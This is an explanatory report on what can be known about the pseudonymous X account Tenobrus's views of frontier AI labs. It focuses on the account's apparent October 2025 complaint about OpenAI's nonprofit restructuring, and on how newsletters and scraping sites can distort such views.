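# Tenobrus on the conduct of frontier AI labs

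## Who is Tenobrus, and how can the account's views be known?

Tenobrus (@tenobrus) is a pseudonymous account on X, formerly Twitter. Its one-line bio is "this endless blue sky is driving me insane", with no mention of an employer, profession or cause. On 17 November 2025 it had 23,082 followers and 40,656 posts, according to *Get live statistics and analysis of Tenobrus's profile on X / Twitter*, a page on SuperX, a third-party site that copies data from X. The account's most-liked posts on that page are mostly jokes and remarks about everyday life. Two respond to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but they are too few and too short to establish the account's views on how AI companies behave.

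The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Their conduct here means what they do and say about safety commitments, staff departures, model releases, corporate governance and public messaging. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version dealt only with catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths that would not have happened without it. The policy has changed a good deal since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has sections on risk reports, external review and governance. Its changelog includes new versions in October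 2024 and March 2025, so a claim that a lab broke its framework can be checked only if the date of the alleged breach is given.

X matters here because a lot of the argument about labs happens there first. On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, with a thread about his safety concerns. Two days later the post had more than 100 million views, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). Another Anthropic employee also posted, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and the two posts led to a lot of news coverage. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026 with a post supporting open AI models, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resumed posting that year after a long silence. xAI, itself one of the labs, acquired X, so people who criticise frontier labs there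 are using a platform that one of them owns.

Axios also pointed out that the people who follow all this are still a tiny share of X's users. X had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, fewer than the 141.5 million on Meta's rival network Threads. The platform's importance also doesn't make every account on it important. People took Coxon's post seriously in large part because of his job. Tenobrus's description claims no such position, so the account's judgements of labs are only as credible as the reasons and evidence given for them.

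Many readers get these arguments second-hand, through newsletters. AINews, which summarises AI discussion on X, Reddit and the chat service Discord every weekday, says it has over 150,000 engineers as readers. One issue in March 2025 covered 433 X accounts, 7 Reddit forums and 29 Discord servers. AINews estimated that it saved the reader 481 minutes of reading, so the email left out almost all of the original discussion. Blogs can put readers further from the source. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to Bryan Cantrill's response to Coxon's post, so a reader who starts from Willison's link is two steps away from what Coxon wrote.

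A newsletter citation reproduces a post, often with the writer's comments, so it keeps more of the original, but it can still mislead. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced an exchange about OpenAI's restructuring. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI opened it by making fun of the company's critics, remarking that OpenAI now had "the same greedy corporate structure" as Patagonia, Anthropic and Coursera. If a quotation stopped before the list of names, his remark would read as an attack on his own employer.

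Mowshowitz kept the replies, which make the sarcasm easy to recognize. Chase Brower answered that the worry was the low share going to OpenAI's nonprofit, and Tyler Johnson said the problems went well beyond valuation. But the exchange appears under a headline containing the word "theft", next to Mowshowitz's argument that no transfer of the kind had ever been larger. A writer making that case will pick posts that bear on it, and someone who knew McLaughlin only from this newsletter would know him only as a defender of the restructuring. A newsletter that quoted Tenobrus would give a similarly partial picture of the account's views, but no such quotation has surfaced.

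The remaining source is the copy on SuperX. Its posts run from June 2024 to November 2025, so they can't include a view on Coxon's resignation or anything else that happened in 2026. The site ranks sixteen of them by likes, which makes the list a poor sample of the account's opinions about AI labs. Those sixteen are about one in 2,500 of the account's posts, and the lowest-ranked has 10,837 likes. A post about private schools from 14 November 2025 had only 803 when SuperX copied it three days later. A careful thread about a safety framework would probably also have had far too few likes to make the list, whatever it argued. The scarcity of lab criticism among the most-liked posts is therefore weak evidence that the account seldom criticises labs.

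The two posts that respond to OpenAI, from 29 September and 28 October 2025, have a different problem because they are quote posts, in which an X user attaches someone else's post and comments on it. SuperX preserves Tenobrus's comments and the addresses of OpenAI's posts, but not what OpenAI wrote. In October, Tenobrus asked, with an expletive, how "this" was legal, but the comment alone doesn't show what "this" was. The September comment, which had 140,556 likes, is a joke about making ten million dollars, and its words alone don't show whether it mocks OpenAI or only uses an OpenAI announcement to set up the joke. Anyone with access to X can follow the two addresses and read OpenAI's posts, unless OpenAI has deleted them.

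## Which labs has Tenobrus praised or criticised, and why?

Tenobrus appears to have judged the conduct of only one lab, OpenAI, in the October 2025 comment "how the fuck was this legal man", which gives no reason. No post about the conduct of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has turned up.

"This" was probably OpenAI's restructuring, though only the text of OpenAI's post could confirm it. X numbers its posts by time, and the number in the URL of OpenAI's post corresponds to about 9 a.m. New York time on 28 October. Tenobrus commented less than four hours later. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the attorneys general of Delaware and California had conditionally approved the restructuring that morning. The past tense also fits a deal that had just closed.

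The deal ended an unusual arrangement in which a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and investors' profits were capped, with the nonprofit receiving anything above the caps. In December 2024 the business proposed to sideline the nonprofit's board completely, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, an attorney who had campaigned against the plan. OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, promising that the nonprofit would keep overseeing and controlling its commercial operations. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from critics to the two attorneys general, acknowledged that this "might be a step in the right direction" but asked for more detail.

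The final version removed the profit caps and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may weigh a public mission against its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit got a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Obsolete reported that Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

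The literal answer to Tenobrus's question is that state attorneys general supervise charities, and the two with authority over this one allowed the deal on conditions. Their decision did not establish that the deal was lawful, as a court ruling would. California's agreement bound only the parties that signed it, the state's attorney general kept the right to act later, and Elon Musk was already suing. But Tenobrus did not explain what the two attorneys general got wrong, which anyone claiming the restructuring was illegal would need to do.

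The comment makes more sense as a complaint that the law should not have allowed this. That complaint also needs a reason, and Tenobrus gave none, so the best one can do is try the two that other critics were giving at the time.

One was money. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, had estimated that the old caps would let investors take up to about $272 billion. If OpenAI eventually has $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would get about $728 billion under the caps, compared with $260 billion from its 26% stake under the new deal. If there is only $300 billion, it would get $28 billion under the caps and $78 billion under the new deal. The two arrangements break even at roughly $370 billion. This arithmetic is crude because it leaves out the right to extra shares, any dilution, and the investors who arrived after Levine made his estimate, who would raise the break-even point. It does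 show that the nonprofit gave up the most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it was aiming for.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to such complaints that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced in the world if the company did well. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the nonprofit would have been richer still under the caps. A better defence is that uncapped shares make it easier to raise money, so 26% of a larger company could be worth more than the old claim on a smaller one. Nobody can check that yet, and the argument is a much stronger reason to offer new investors uncapped shares than to lift the caps for people who had already invested.

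The other complaint was about control, and the critics had won a good deal on this. The attorneys general secured 20 requirements, by 80,000 Hours' count. Only the nonprofit can appoint or remove the company's directors. Those directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. But the two boards started out almost identical, and OpenAI had a year to find at least two directors who would sit only on the nonprofit's. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

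There was a reasonable case that the deal was too generous to investors, and a weaker one that the nonprofit had formally lost control. It is unclear whether Tenobrus held either view, and the comment may not record a settled opinion. Three days earlier, on 25 October, the account had backed away from a post suggesting that America become a Christian nation again, calling it "my in-the-moment emotional reaction". No similar follow-up to the OpenAI comment has turned up, nor has any change of mind about a lab.

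The account was friendlier about OpenAI's products. On 22 October it said there was "a pretty high chance" that it would adopt Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, for everyday use. It expected some rough edges but thought the browser looked "genuinely extremely useful". This praise for a product is compatible with thinking the company's corporate structure scandalous. SuperX recorded 3,701 views for the post about Atlas and about 1.5 million for the question about legality, so most people who saw Tenobrus's opinion of OpenAI that month would have seen only the hostile one.
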